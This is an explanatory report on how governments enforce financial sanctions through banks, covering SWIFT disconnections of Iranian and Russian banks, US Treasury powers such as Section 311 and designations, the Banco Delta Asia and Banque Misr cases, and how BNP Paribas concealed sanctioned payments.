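This rule does not depend on the dollar. US export controls apply to American goods wherever they are, and to some foreign goods made with American technology or tools. A Dubai bank that knowingly financed the illegal resale of an American chip could break the rule even if everybody paid in dirhams.

Banks can help enforce a broad export ban more easily than a narrow one. US controls cover nearly all chips bound for Russia, Belarus or Iran, regardless of brand or where they were made, so a bank that sees an electronics dealer shipping to Russia already has reason to ask questions. The restrictions on advanced AI chips for China depend on technical performance, so the bank would need to know the exact model. FATF reports that American banks have used the Russia code more often than the global one, mainly because the Russian restrictions are broader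 and easier to recognize in the information banks receive. The Russia code is also more than a year older, which may explain some of the difference.

### Ten million payments

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 100 are for an illicit weapons program. If its software flags 90 percent of the illicit payments and 0.1 percent of the lawful ones, it will flag 90 illicit payments and about 10,000 lawful ones.

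| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 illicit payments | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 lawful payments | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

The bank gets about 10,090 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. If an employee spends half an hour on each, the work takes about 5,000 hours, or 56 hours for every illicit payment found. The employee must also recognize a real alarm when it comes, after about a hundred false ones in a row.

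These numbers are invented, but the rarity is realistic. The large Iran-linked payments that FinCEN counted in 2024 made up fewer than one in 100,000 payments on Fedwire and CHIPS.

Catching more of the illicit payments hardly raises the chance that a flagged payment is illicit. Flagging fewer innocent payments helps much more, as does searching a smaller group in which illicit payments are more common. The last row below assumes that the bank can pick out 100,000 payments by dealers in sensitive goods, and that these include 80 of the 100 illicit payments.

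| Change to the test | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every illicit payment | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Searches only the 100,000 payments by dealers | 72 | 100 | 42% |

A bank that searches only the smaller group misses 28 illicit payments instead of 10, but it has 172 alarms, few enough to investigate properly. To identify that group, the bank needs information about its customers' trade, which is why the American guidance directs banks to shipping data.

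A bank has reason to tolerate many alarms, because it may be penalized for letting an illicit payment through, while its customers bear much of the harm when it wrongly delays a payment. Mallard and Hanson describe compliance officers adopting a "blind proceduralism", in which following the procedure protects the bank if a violation is later discovered. Reports filed for that reason add to the number investigators have to read.

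### Applying the model to another technology

Governments that wanted banks to help enforce a ban on another technology would need a list of people and companies to refuse. FATF could take its list from the Security Council, but the Council has added nobody to its North Korea list in almost a decade. In 2024 it also failed to renew the panel of experts whose reports many countries relied on to assess the risk. If the Council could not agree on a list for that technology, countries would have to use their own, and a company refused in one country could bank in another.

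A ban would also need a definition of the banned conduct. FATF has used a working definition of proliferation financing since 2010, but its 2025 study still proposed that FATF adopt an official one within five years. Banks can screen names without a definition, because a listed company is flagged whatever it buys. Prosecutors have more trouble without one, because a foreign court may refuse to help with conduct that is not a crime in its own country. For dual-use goods, a bank could apply a definition based on a model number or measured performance more easily than one based on the buyer's intentions.

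Banks would then need data on the goods. At present, a bank that wants to check an export licence has to ask its customer for a copy, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not confirm licences to third parties. Governments could require every payment for a controlled item to carry its licence number, and let banks check the number. A smuggler would describe the item as something else, so customs officers would still have to compare the payment with the goods shipped.

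Finally, a body would have to judge whether countries were making their banks comply, and bad ratings would need to have consequences for those countries. The body would need the main producers and buyers of the technology as members, and would have to keep them through political conflicts. FATF includes both the United States and China, but it suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

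## How Iranian banks were disconnected from SWIFT

A government can freeze a bank's money without taking away its ability to send payment orders. The EU froze the assets of Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, in July 2010, but the bank could still use SWIFT until March 2012. The EU had to adopt a new rule to cut it off, because SWIFT's obligation to exclude a bank comes from European law.

### Who owns SWIFT and who can give it orders

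SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. About 2,400 of the institutions that use it are shareholders, and they elect a board of 25 directors. SWIFT reallocates shares every three years based on message traffic. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2023), the board therefore represents the countries that send the most messages.

The central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies that includes the United States, oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank, with Belgium's central bank in the lead. According to Financial Forum, a Belgian finance journal, the overseers concentrate on operational risks such as hacking and breakdowns. A wider forum, created in 2012, also includes the central banks of China and Russia.

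SWIFT's overseers have long relied on persuasion. Versluys (2025), in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, describes a new Belgian law, which was due to take effect in early 2026, that makes their expectations enforceable and adds rules on the independence of directors. But the law is meant to keep SWIFT safe and reliable, and the Federal Reserve's role in the oversight gives it information and influence without the power to remove a bank.

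European competition law limits SWIFT's freedom to exclude banks. In the 1997 case over the French postal service, the European Commission treated SWIFT as a monopoly with a duty of open access. SWIFT therefore needs a good legal reason to refuse a qualified bank, and EU sanctions provide one. SWIFT says it cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow and, as a Belgian company, must comply with EU regulations.

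The United States has less direct ways to pressure SWIFT. It has authority over SWIFT's American data center, which let the Treasury subpoena payment messages after 2001. It can also threaten SWIFT's directors, who represent large banks that generally need access to dollars. A director who ignores such a threat may put both their own finances and their employer's business at risk.

### The disconnection of March 2012

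In early 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, began a campaign against SWIFT, arguing that it was violating American and European sanctions by serving Iranian banks. SWIFT denied breaking any sanctions and said that regulators had confirmed this. The EU later introduced a new ban, which supports SWIFT's reading of European law because the ban would have been unnecessary if the old rules had already covered messaging.

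In February the US Senate Banking Committee approved a text that would authorize sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian financial institutions. The committee's approval did not make the text law, but SWIFT quickly indicated that it would comply with any arrangement the EU and the United States developed, according to the political economist Nölke in *Infrastructural Geoeconomics*.

On March 15, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) added one sentence to the EU's existing sanctions on Iran, banning the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to anyone whose assets the EU had frozen. From then on, whenever the EU froze an Iranian bank's assets, SWIFT also had to disconnect the bank.

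SWIFT (2012) announced the same day that it would comply, after the Belgian Treasury confirmed that the ban applied to it. The banks had two days' notice before losing access at 4 p.m. GMT on Saturday, March 17. Lázaro Campos, SWIFT's chief executive, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

Accounts differ on how many banks lost access. Nölke counts 24 institutions, while DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported some 30. In an FDD (2012) press release, Mark Dubowitz, director of the Washington policy institute, called Iran the first country "to be thrown out of SWIFT". That overstated the ban, which covered only the banks on the EU's list, so other Iranian banks could stay connected.

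The order of events suggests that the Senate committee's threat hastened the decision, but the EU might have acted anyway. It had its own concerns about Iran's nuclear program and had been freezing Iranian banks' assets since 2010.

### What the cut-off added

By March 2012 the listed banks had lost much of their foreign business. The United States closed the last general route for Iranian dollar payments in 2008. In December 2011 Congress threatened the American accounts of foreign banks that did significant business with Iran's central bank. The EU had frozen the listed banks' assets, and in January 2012 it agreed to phase out imports of Iranian oil.

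Losing SWIFT mainly affected payments that these measures had not already stopped. Suppose a Turkish company owed money to an Iranian supplier, and both the company and a listed Iranian bank had accounts at the same Turkish bank. The Turkish bank could transfer the money in lira on its own books, without involving an American or European bank. Before March 17, the two banks could exchange instructions over SWIFT. Afterwards, they had to use less convenient channels such as telex or telephone, or go through an Iranian bank that still had SWIFT access.

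Substitutes for SWIFT are slow and error-prone, and a bank may not trust them. For a bank with thousands of payments a day, the added work could make much of its foreign business impractical.

Nölke thinks disconnecting Iranian banks from SWIFT merely added to American sanctions on banks that dealt with Iran. Those sanctions were more powerful, in Nölke's view, because they threatened a foreign bank's access to dollars. Nölke quotes an assessment that disconnection was the most effective single sanction available, a "nuclear option", and thinks this gives SWIFT too much credit.

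This is hard to test with economic data from 2012 because so many measures took effect within a few months. A fall in Iran's trade after March could have resulted from the oil embargo, the threat to foreign banks or the loss of SWIFT. Comparing Iranian banks that kept their SWIFT connection with those that lost it would not settle the question either, because the banks that lost it were the same ones under an EU asset freeze.

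The effect of regaining SWIFT access in 2016 is also hard to isolate. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, the EU removed many Iranian banks from its sanctions list, which allowed SWIFT to reconnect them. MEED's *Iranian banks to return to Swift* (2016) reported that the head of Iran's chamber of commerce expected reconnection by the end of January. Removal from the list also ended a bank's asset freeze, so a foreign bank that resumed business with it could have been responding to either change.

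### The 2018 suspension

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement and announced that American sanctions would return. The European parties stayed in the agreement. According to Farrell and Newman, Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". In August the EU extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran.

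SWIFT now faced conflicting demands. Many Iranian banks were no longer on the EU's list, so the messaging ban did not apply to them. But the Trump administration threatened to sanction SWIFT's board if the company kept working with Iran.

On November 5, the day the American sanctions took full effect, SWIFT announced that it was suspending certain Iranian banks. It called the step "regrettable" and said it had acted in the interest of the stability and integrity of the wider financial system. Reuters noted that SWIFT did not mention the sanctions, according to Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability, integrity of global financial*. The blocking statute gave SWIFT a strong legal reason not to mention them.

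SWIFT now calls the 2018 suspension an "isolated event" and attributes it to an assessment of the economic situation. It names the EU regulation that required the disconnections of 2012 and 2022, but names none for 2018.

SWIFT's explanation may still be partly true. American sanctions on SWIFT could have forced banks everywhere to choose between their messaging network and their access to dollars, which would have endangered financial stability. In that case, SWIFT protected the financial system by giving in to the American threat.

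A full attack on SWIFT would also have hurt the United States, because American banks rely on the network. A threat against individual directors was more credible because Washington could have frozen their American assets without interrupting payment messages. SWIFT also had little business to lose by giving in, since many foreign banks were already avoiding Iran.

European governments then created the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) to allow payments for trade with Iran without using correspondent banks, CHIPS or SWIFT. Nölke considers it a failure. Although European governments could object to the American sanctions, they could not make private banks risk ignoring them.

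### Russia and the value of agreement

According to Nölke, Washington proposed disconnecting Russia from SWIFT when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The EU did not order the disconnection, and SWIFT did not carry it out. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU and its allies agreed to exclude selected Russian banks.

EU rules forced SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022 and three more in June. Four Belarusian banks also lost access that year. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) explains that the ban on Russian banks also covered any subsidiary in Russia that was more than half owned by a listed bank. Without this rule, a bank could have moved its payments to a subsidiary with a different name.

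Nölke counts 13 Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT, including three that came under further EU sanctions in early 2023. SWIFT's own history mentions no disconnections that year, and Financial Forum (2023) puts the total at ten, so those three probably faced other sanctions but kept their access to SWIFT.

| Case | European position | American position | SWIFT's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 | EU banned messaging for listed banks | Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT | Disconnected the listed banks |
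| Russia, 2014 | No order to disconnect | Proposed disconnection | Kept Russian banks connected |
| North Korea, 2017 | Belgium ordered SWIFT to block banks under UN sanctions | Supported the UN sanctions | Disconnected those banks, then the remaining ones |
| Iran, 2018 | EU objected to US sanctions | Threatened SWIFT's board | Suspended certain banks |
| Russia, 2022 | EU banned messaging for selected banks | Agreed | Disconnected the selected banks |

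European agreement gave the 2022 disconnections of Russian banks a clear legal basis but also limited them. Some politicians wanted to exclude every Russian bank at once, but others worried about the consequences for European banks and companies with close ties to Russia, and European countries were still paying for Russian gas. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, stayed connected until June. When the United States relies on EU law to disconnect banks, it has to accept the EU's choice of targets and timing.

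### How far Washington needs Europe

The 2018 suspension showed that American pressure can replace the agreement between allies that Farrell and Newman thought necessary. The 2014 case suggests that an American request alone is not enough. The explicit threat to SWIFT's board in 2018 may explain the different outcomes, though the targets also differed greatly.

Iran had few banking ties left by 2018, and European banks had little to gain from defending them. Washington would find it much harder to disconnect the banks of a major trading partner over European objections, because European banks could lose a large volume of business and the EU would have more reason to protect SWIFT. Washington might still succeed, but its success with Iran is weak evidence that it would.

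Washington can block dollar payments without SWIFT's cooperation, because American banks must refuse forbidden payments however the orders reach them. SWIFT matters more for payments in euros, yuan and other currencies, which can clear without an American bank. European consent therefore makes the most difference for these payments, over which Washington has the least control.

The EU can also act without Washington's approval, because its orders bind SWIFT. It ordered SWIFT to exclude more Russian institutions in March and July 2025, and in July it also widened the messaging ban into a transaction ban, which stops European companies from doing any business with the listed banks. But the EU cannot use SWIFT to shut a bank out of the dollar system if American banks are willing to handle the payments.

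### After the UN sanctions returned

On August 28, 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the nuclear agreement. Their notice started a 30-day procedure known as snapback, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council did not, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

Two days later the EU also restored its sanctions. They again covered Iran's central bank and several major commercial banks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3* (2025). *Bank Mellat (EU)*, an entry in a sanctions database, records that the EU listed the bank in July 2010, suspended the listing in January 2016 and restored it on September 29, 2025.

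The EU kept the SWIFT ban in its rules even after it delisted many banks, and in October 2023 it decided to extend the ban. Mayer Brown's *EU Reintroduces Sanctions Against Iran Following UN Snapback* (2025) explains that the ban therefore applied automatically to banks when the EU restored them to the asset-freeze list.

The EU's 2025 relisting probably changed little in the daily business of banks that SWIFT had already suspended in 2018. The main difference was legal, because SWIFT could have lifted its own suspension whenever it judged the risk acceptable, but it must comply with an EU order. Any relisted bank that was not suspended in 2018 would have lost its connection, though SWIFT's published history lists no Iranian disconnections in 2025.

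The EU also restricted Iranian banks in ways that do not depend on SWIFT. European banks may not open new correspondent relationships with them, and most transfers between them need permission. There are exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid. For these purposes, a European bank only has to notify the authorities of transfers of €10,000 or more, and only needs permission for those of €100,000 or more. These exceptions may help little if the Iranian bank has no reliable messaging link or no European bank wants its business.

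Iran had built substitutes for SWIFT by then. In 2023, according to the International Chamber of Commerce, a deputy governor of Iran's central bank said that 56 banks in Iran, four of them foreign, used its messaging platform, SEPAM. SEPAM can connect to Russia's equivalent, so the two countries' banks can exchange payment orders without SWIFT. The U.S. Treasury said in 2026 that Iranian banks also use private companies as intermediaries for payments elsewhere.

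In September 2026 Britain imposed restrictions on five Iranian banks. Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, dismissed them as having no practical effect, according to *Iran dismisses new UK sanctions on banks as having no practical effect* (2026) by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Hemmati had reason to play down the damage, but new restrictions do less harm to banks that have already lost most of their British and European business.

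European consent may matter more when Washington wants to lift sanctions. In June 2026 the White House was trying to undo decades of sanctions on Iran to halt the war there, and banks were struggling to work out what they could legally do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026). The United States can lift its own sanctions, but it can't release SWIFT from an EU ban. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) requires unanimity for changes to the EU's own list, so a single member government could keep a listed Iranian bank off SWIFT even if Washington wanted it reconnected.

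## How the Treasury bars a foreign bank from dollar accounts

The US Treasury cuts a foreign bank off from dollars by giving orders to the American banks that hold its accounts. OFAC can designate the foreign bank, which freezes its American assets and bars Americans from nearly all business with it. OFAC can also take the narrower step of making American banks close or restrict the foreign bank's correspondent accounts. Separately, FinCEN can ban those accounts under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act if it considers the bank a money laundering danger.

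### Designation and account bans

Suppose a bank in Dubai has $200 million in an account at Citi and has made payments for Iranian front companies. If OFAC designates the bank, Citi must freeze the $200 million. The bank still owns the money but can't move it without OFAC's permission. OFAC gives no warning, since the bank could use the time to empty the account.

The grounds for designation can be broad. Executive Order 13902 lets OFAC designate anyone who operates in the financial sector of the Iranian economy. In 2026 OFAC applied it to a bank in Iraq and to a Pakistani bank employee in Dubai.

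If OFAC only bans the Dubai bank's correspondent accounts, Citi must close the account, but the bank can take its $200 million elsewhere. Americans may still do other business with it, such as selling it software. Under the Iran rules, the Treasury must first find that the bank "knowingly" did a kind of business listed in the rules, such as handling significant payments for certain Iranian banks. "Knowingly" also covers a bank that should have known, so careless checking can be enough. Bank of Kunlun lost its American accounts under this power in 2012.

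OFAC adds banned banks to its public CAPTA List. If it imposes "strict conditions" instead, it publishes them in an order or regulation. Such conditions could cap the size of payments or allow only personal remittances.

### Section 311 and its five measures

Section 311, codified in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, requires the Treasury secretary to have "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a target is of "primary money laundering concern". The target can be a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions. FinCEN, which exercises this power for the secretary, has barred accounts for all Iranian financial institutions since 2019. FinCEN (2025) also proposed a ban aimed at payments involving ten gambling businesses in Mexico.

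| Measure | What FinCEN can require of American banks |
|---|---|
| First | Keep records or file reports on certain payments, including who sent the money and who really owns it |
| Second | Find out who really owns certain accounts that foreigners hold in the United States |
| Third | Identify the foreign bank's customers who can use a payable-through account, one that the foreign bank opens in the United States for its customers to use directly |
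| Fourth | Identify the foreign bank's customers whose payments go through an ordinary correspondent account |
| Fifth | Close correspondent and payable-through accounts, or keep them only under conditions |

FinCEN can impose the first four measures immediately by order, but an order lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. It can impose the fifth, which is the harshest, only by regulation, and that takes longer.

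Before acting, FinCEN must consult the State Department, the attorney general, the Federal Reserve and other regulators, though none of them has a veto. It must consider whether other countries have acted, what the measure would cost American banks, and how it would affect the payment system, lawful business and foreign policy. It must also consider how much criminals use the bank and how much lawful business it does. FinCEN does not have to show that the bank's managers knew about the laundering.

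FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) would apply the fifth measure to the five branches that Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank, has in the United Arab Emirates. American banks would have to close the branches' three accounts. They would also have to take reasonable steps to refuse payments that involve the branches but come through another foreign bank's account.

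If an American bank knew or had reason to believe that a foreign bank served the branches, it would have to warn that bank. A foreign bank that let the branches use its American account could lose the account, so a Dubai bank might drop the branches as customers to protect its dollar business. FinCEN excluded the parent bank in Cairo from the ban, but the parent would probably get the same warning and have to keep the branches out of its New York accounts.

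In *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*, Pape (2026) points out that the proposal would affect every American correspondent bank. FinCEN expects the cost to be small because banks could add the branches to their existing screening software. But that software could miss a payment order that didn't name the branches.

| | Designation | Correspondent-account ban | Section 311, fifth measure |
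|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in Iran cases | Operating in Iran's financial sector, among other grounds | Certain business with Iran | "Primary money laundering concern" |
| What the Treasury must find | That the bank meets the grounds | That the bank knew or should have known | Reasonable grounds for the concern |
| Procedure | Listing without warning | Listing; conditions need a published order or regulation | Proposal, public comment, final rule |
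| Effect | Frozen assets and almost no dealings with Americans | Closed US accounts | Closed US accounts and warnings to other foreign banks |

### Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was a small bank with eight branches in Macau, a Chinese territory. In September 2005 the Treasury called it "a willing pawn" of the North Korean government and accused it of helping launder money. On September 20, FinCEN published its finding and proposed to bar the bank from American correspondent accounts.

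The proposal did not yet forbid anything, but Caixin Global's *Macao Bank Finally Freed From US Sanctions Over North Korea Money Laundering* (2020) reports that it set off a run on the bank. Depositors had good reason to hurry because the bank stood to lose its dollar business, and anyone who waited might find that others had already withdrawn the available cash.

Macau's government took over management of the bank and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Section 311 does not let the Treasury freeze money, so the United States needed the local authorities' cooperation to get the accounts frozen.

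Other banks in Asia and Europe then closed North Korean accounts or turned away new business, although FinCEN had acted against only one bank. Their caution made commercial sense. If a bank earns $50 million a year from dollar business, a 1 percent chance of losing that business costs it an average of $500,000 a year. Few North Korean customers would have been worth that much. The UN imposed its own financial sanctions in October 2006, so FinCEN's action explains the early withdrawals better than the later ones.

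The freeze also disrupted diplomacy. For about a year, North Korea stayed away from six-country talks on its nuclear program, and during that time it tested its first nuclear weapon. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its main reactor, and the United States promised to resolve the dispute over the bank.

On March 19, 2007, the US government published the final rule barring Banco Delta Asia from American accounts. The same day, an American official announced in Beijing that North Korea would get its $25 million back, but the rule made the money hard to return. Macau was willing to release it, but Bank of China would not accept the transfer, and American diplomats spent weeks looking for another bank. Other banks had almost nothing to gain from taking the money, and doing so would have meant dealing with a bank that the Treasury had just banned.

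In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York itself sent the money to Russia's central bank, which passed it to a Russian commercial bank where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut down the reactor the following month.

The Treasury could order American banks to refuse Banco Delta Asia, and foreign banks also avoided it to protect themselves. But the Treasury could not make a commercial bank accept the money, even for a payment the US government wanted. A government that offers to lift financial sanctions in return for concessions may therefore have trouble keeping its promise.

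Banco Delta Asia insisted that it had followed the rules, and it agreed to two independent investigations, but FinCEN still kept the ban, according to Caixin Global. The bank sued in 2013. FinCEN repealed the ban as part of a settlement on August 10, 2020, more than 13 years after imposing it. FinCEN (2020) also withdrew its original finding but said it would reassess whether the bank was still a money laundering concern, which gave cautious American banks little reason to reopen an account for it.

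### Operation Economic Outcast

FinCEN was slow to bring Section 311 cases for some years. According to an anonymous source in *Behind the Scenes, US Officials Wield Patriot Act Power* (2023), a FinCEN investigations unit of about 30 people had not publicly concluded a case in its first three and a half years. The pace has since picked up, and in 2026 FinCEN proposed bans on Switzerland's MBaer Merchant Bank and on two groups of bank branches in the Emirates.

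The two Emirati cases belong to a wider campaign. On August 24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast to cut Iran's remaining financial ties. About two months earlier, the White House had been trying to lift sanctions on the country. Bessent called the operation "an economic onslaught" and threatened secondary sanctions on anyone doing business with several sectors of Iran's economy, according to MLex's *Iran secondary-sanctions risk expanded under US 'Operation Economic Outcast'*.

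| Bank | Step taken | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Banque Misr, UAE branches | Section 311 proposal | Handling about $1.8 billion for suspected Iranian front companies |
| Golden Global Yatirim Bankasi, Türkiye | Designation | Turning Iranian oil revenue into cash and gold |
| VTB Bank, Russia | Designation | Involvement in Iranian sanctions evasion |
| International Development Bank, Iraq | Designation | Giving Iran access to dollars |
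| United Bank Limited, UAE branches | Section 311 proposal | Handling more than $775 million for suspected Iranian front companies |

The Treasury announced the case against Banque Misr's branches on August 28. Russo (2026), in *Iran War Day 183*, quotes Bessent as saying that the bank "decided to find out the hard way". FinCEN's notice proposed the ban without setting a start date. The 30 days that Russo gives for the ban to take effect were the period for public comment.

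FinCEN linked 103 of the branches' customers to possible Iranian shadow banking between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of the $1.8 billion in suspicious payments moved in the last 12 months of that period, compared with about $850 million a year in the first 18 months. The payments had already slowed by roughly 40 percent, perhaps because the branches had improved their checks, or because Iran had found other banks or had less money to move.

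FinCEN considered milder measures and rejected them. It argued that collecting senders' names would not help much, because front companies would give their own names. FinCEN also thought it already knew enough about the branches' customers, so more reports would burden American banks without stopping the payments. It assumed that some of the branches' business was lawful but conceded that it did not know how much.

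The proposal does not seem to have caused a run like the one at Banco Delta Asia. The National's *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches* (2026) reported on August 30 that the UAE central bank had ordered an urgent investigation. By the end of that day, the Emirati and Egyptian central banks had jointly announced that the branches were operating as usual, according to The National's *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'* (2026). Both central banks had reason to calm depositors, and their statement does not show whether American banks kept the three accounts open. Still, depositors have less reason to panic when a government owns the bank. The branches also had about $6 billion in assets, and FinCEN expected that they could continue lawful business in other currencies.

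OFAC designated the Turkish bank on September 4, accusing it of helping Iran bring oil revenue from China to Türkiye, as Fortune's *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran transfer oil revenue* (2026) reported. The designation took effect without a comment period and immediately froze any assets the bank had in the United States.

The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* announced the designation of VTB, one of Russia's largest banks. OFAC had already frozen VTB's American assets in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so the designation probably changed less than the headline suggested. But VTB would now stay blocked even if Washington lifted its sanctions on Russia, and foreign banks that deal with VTB have a new reason to worry.

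On October 5 OFAC sent a notice to foreign banks generally, warning that those still doing business with Iran or its financial sector risked sanctions. The threatened sanctions included correspondent-account bans, which the Treasury had not used in any of the five cases in the table. Such a warning takes the Treasury little effort and may influence banks it has never investigated. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) adds that a company's payment can fail even if its supplier is not under sanctions, because a bank several steps down the chain, which the company never chose, has lost its correspondent.

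OFAC designated Iraq's International Development Bank on October 15. The Treasury said that Iranian companies had set up the bank to supply Iran with dollars, and that it had abused a now-defunct dollar auction, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026). The State Department designated a Cuban bank the same day under a separate order on Cuba. The Treasury said the Cuban bank had served an Iranian bank since at least 2022.

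The proposal against the Emirati branches of United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank, followed on December 2. The Treasury estimated that the branches had processed more than $775 million for suspected front companies since January 2024 (Lawder, Shahid and Maccioni, *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*, 2026). OFAC also designated Omer Farooq Butt, who managed client relationships at a Dubai branch. The Treasury accused him of using false documents and inside information to help Iranian networks avoid the bank's checks (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*, 2026). The proposal is too recent to have shown much effect.

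The Treasury probably used Section 311 because it allowed action against these branches alone. A branch is legally part of its parent, so OFAC would have had trouble freezing the branches' assets without also affecting a large bank in Egypt or Pakistan. Under Section 311, FinCEN could write a rule that covered the Emirati branches and expressly excluded the rest of each bank.

### What a targeted bank can challenge

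A bank facing a Section 311 ban can object before the rule becomes final. Banque Misr had until October 1 to do so, according to Didit (2026), which sells identity checks. But a bank may not know enough about the case to answer it. FinCEN relied partly on non-public information and named only three of the 103 companies. Its figures for those three total about $62 million, or between 3 and 4 percent of the $1.8 billion.

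The branches processed more than $29 million for one of the three, Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, between March and July 2025. OFAC did not designate the company until July 2026, so the branches could not have found it on the American sanctions list at the time. The bank might argue this in its defense, but FinCEN does not have to prove that the branches knew about the Iranian connection.

Section 311 itself gives the bank no right to judicial review, but once a rule is final, the bank can ask an American court to set it aside under ordinary administrative law. The government may then give the judge classified evidence without showing it to the bank.

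A designated bank can petition OFAC to remove it from the list. It can argue that OFAC made a mistake, or that it has since changed its owners or dropped the customers concerned. It can also sue, but judges usually defer to the government on national security. The bank's American assets normally stay frozen while it petitions or sues. Banks on the CAPTA List can also petition OFAC.

The U.S. Treasury sometimes reverses itself. Its *311 Actions* records that the department withdrew actions against VEF Banka, a Latvian bank, and rescinded its finding against Ukraine.

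A court victory may come too late to save the bank. FBME, a bank chartered in Tanzania, did most of its business in Cyprus. FinCEN proposed a rule against it in July 2014, and within days Cyprus's central bank took control of FBME's branch there. In August 2015 an American judge temporarily blocked the final rule. The judge thought FinCEN had probably disclosed too little of its unclassified evidence and had not properly considered milder measures. FinCEN issued a new version in 2016, and the court upheld it in 2017. By then Cyprus had revoked the branch's licence.

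## How fines made foreign banks enforce US sanctions

Cutting a very large bank off from dollars would also hurt its customers and the banks that trade with it. American authorities have usually fined the big European banks that broke sanctions and let them keep clearing dollars in New York. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, paid by far the most. In June 2014 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion for moving dollars for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

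### How BNP Paribas hid its customers

The bank's admissions are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. Sudan accounted for most of the money. President Clinton imposed an embargo on the country in November 1997, and shortly afterwards BNP's subsidiary in Geneva became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese state bank. Nearly all the major Sudanese banks eventually held dollar accounts with the subsidiary. By 2006 it managed letters of credit, which guarantee payment to an exporter, for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports.

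Most of this trade was in dollars, so the payments had to pass through American banks' screening software, which also looked for words such as "Sudan". BNP left both those words and the customers' names out of its payment messages. Sudanese banks asked not to be mentioned, and BNP employees stamped the orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO" before processing them. Until 2004, the bank's written policy was to keep Sudanese names out of messages to American banks.

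BNP often used cover payments, in which a bank splits one payment into two messages. The bank sends the first, with the customers' details, straight to the receiving bank. It sends the second to an American bank to have the dollars moved, and at the time that message could name only the banks. In 2009 SWIFT introduced a format that includes the customers' names in the second message too.

BNP also used what its staff called satellite banks, which were neither Sudanese nor American. If a Sudanese bank wanted to pay a supplier $1 million, the payment took two steps:

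| Step | What happened | What the American bank saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BNP Geneva moved $1 million on its own books from the Sudanese bank's account to the satellite bank's account | Nothing |
| 2 | The satellite bank told its American correspondent to pay the supplier | A payment from the satellite bank |

Staff often left a day or two between the steps so that nobody could match the two amounts. In 2005 a compliance officer in Geneva counted nine Arab banks whose accounts there served only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks.

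Early pressure from regulators made BNP more careful about hiding the business. In 2004 the New York Fed and the state's bank regulator found serious weaknesses in how BNP's New York branch checked foreign payments. BNP executives then moved the Sudanese payments to an American bank that BNP did not own. A law firm had advised that BNP might escape penalties if its American branches were not involved. In 2006 lawyers warned that this arrangement was unsafe, and that July the bank acknowledged in a new policy that US sanctions applied to dollar payments by foreign banks. It stopped the Sudanese dollar business only in June 2007, after OFAC officials had raised the matter with the New York branch.

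BNP's Cuban business lasted until 2010. When an American bank blocked a Cuban payment, BNP sometimes deleted the reference to Cuba and resent it through another American bank. The Iranian business lasted longer. In December 2011, a British bank blocked a payment for one of BNP's customers, a gas trader registered in Dubai, because of the trader's ties to Iran. A month later, the American branch of a German bank refused another. BNP kept making the trader's payments until November 2012, although it had promised American prosecutors in 2010 that it would cooperate.

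### What the bank paid

The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions* gives the two parts of the penalty, a forfeiture of more than $8.8 billion and a criminal fine of $140 million. The forfeiture matches the payments that BNP admitted making illegally:

| Country | Illegal payments |
|---|---|
| Sudan, July 2006 to June 2007 | $6.4 billion |
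| Cuba, up to 2010 | $1.75 billion |
| Iran, 2009 and December 2011 to November 2012 | $0.69 billion |
| Total | $8.83 billion |

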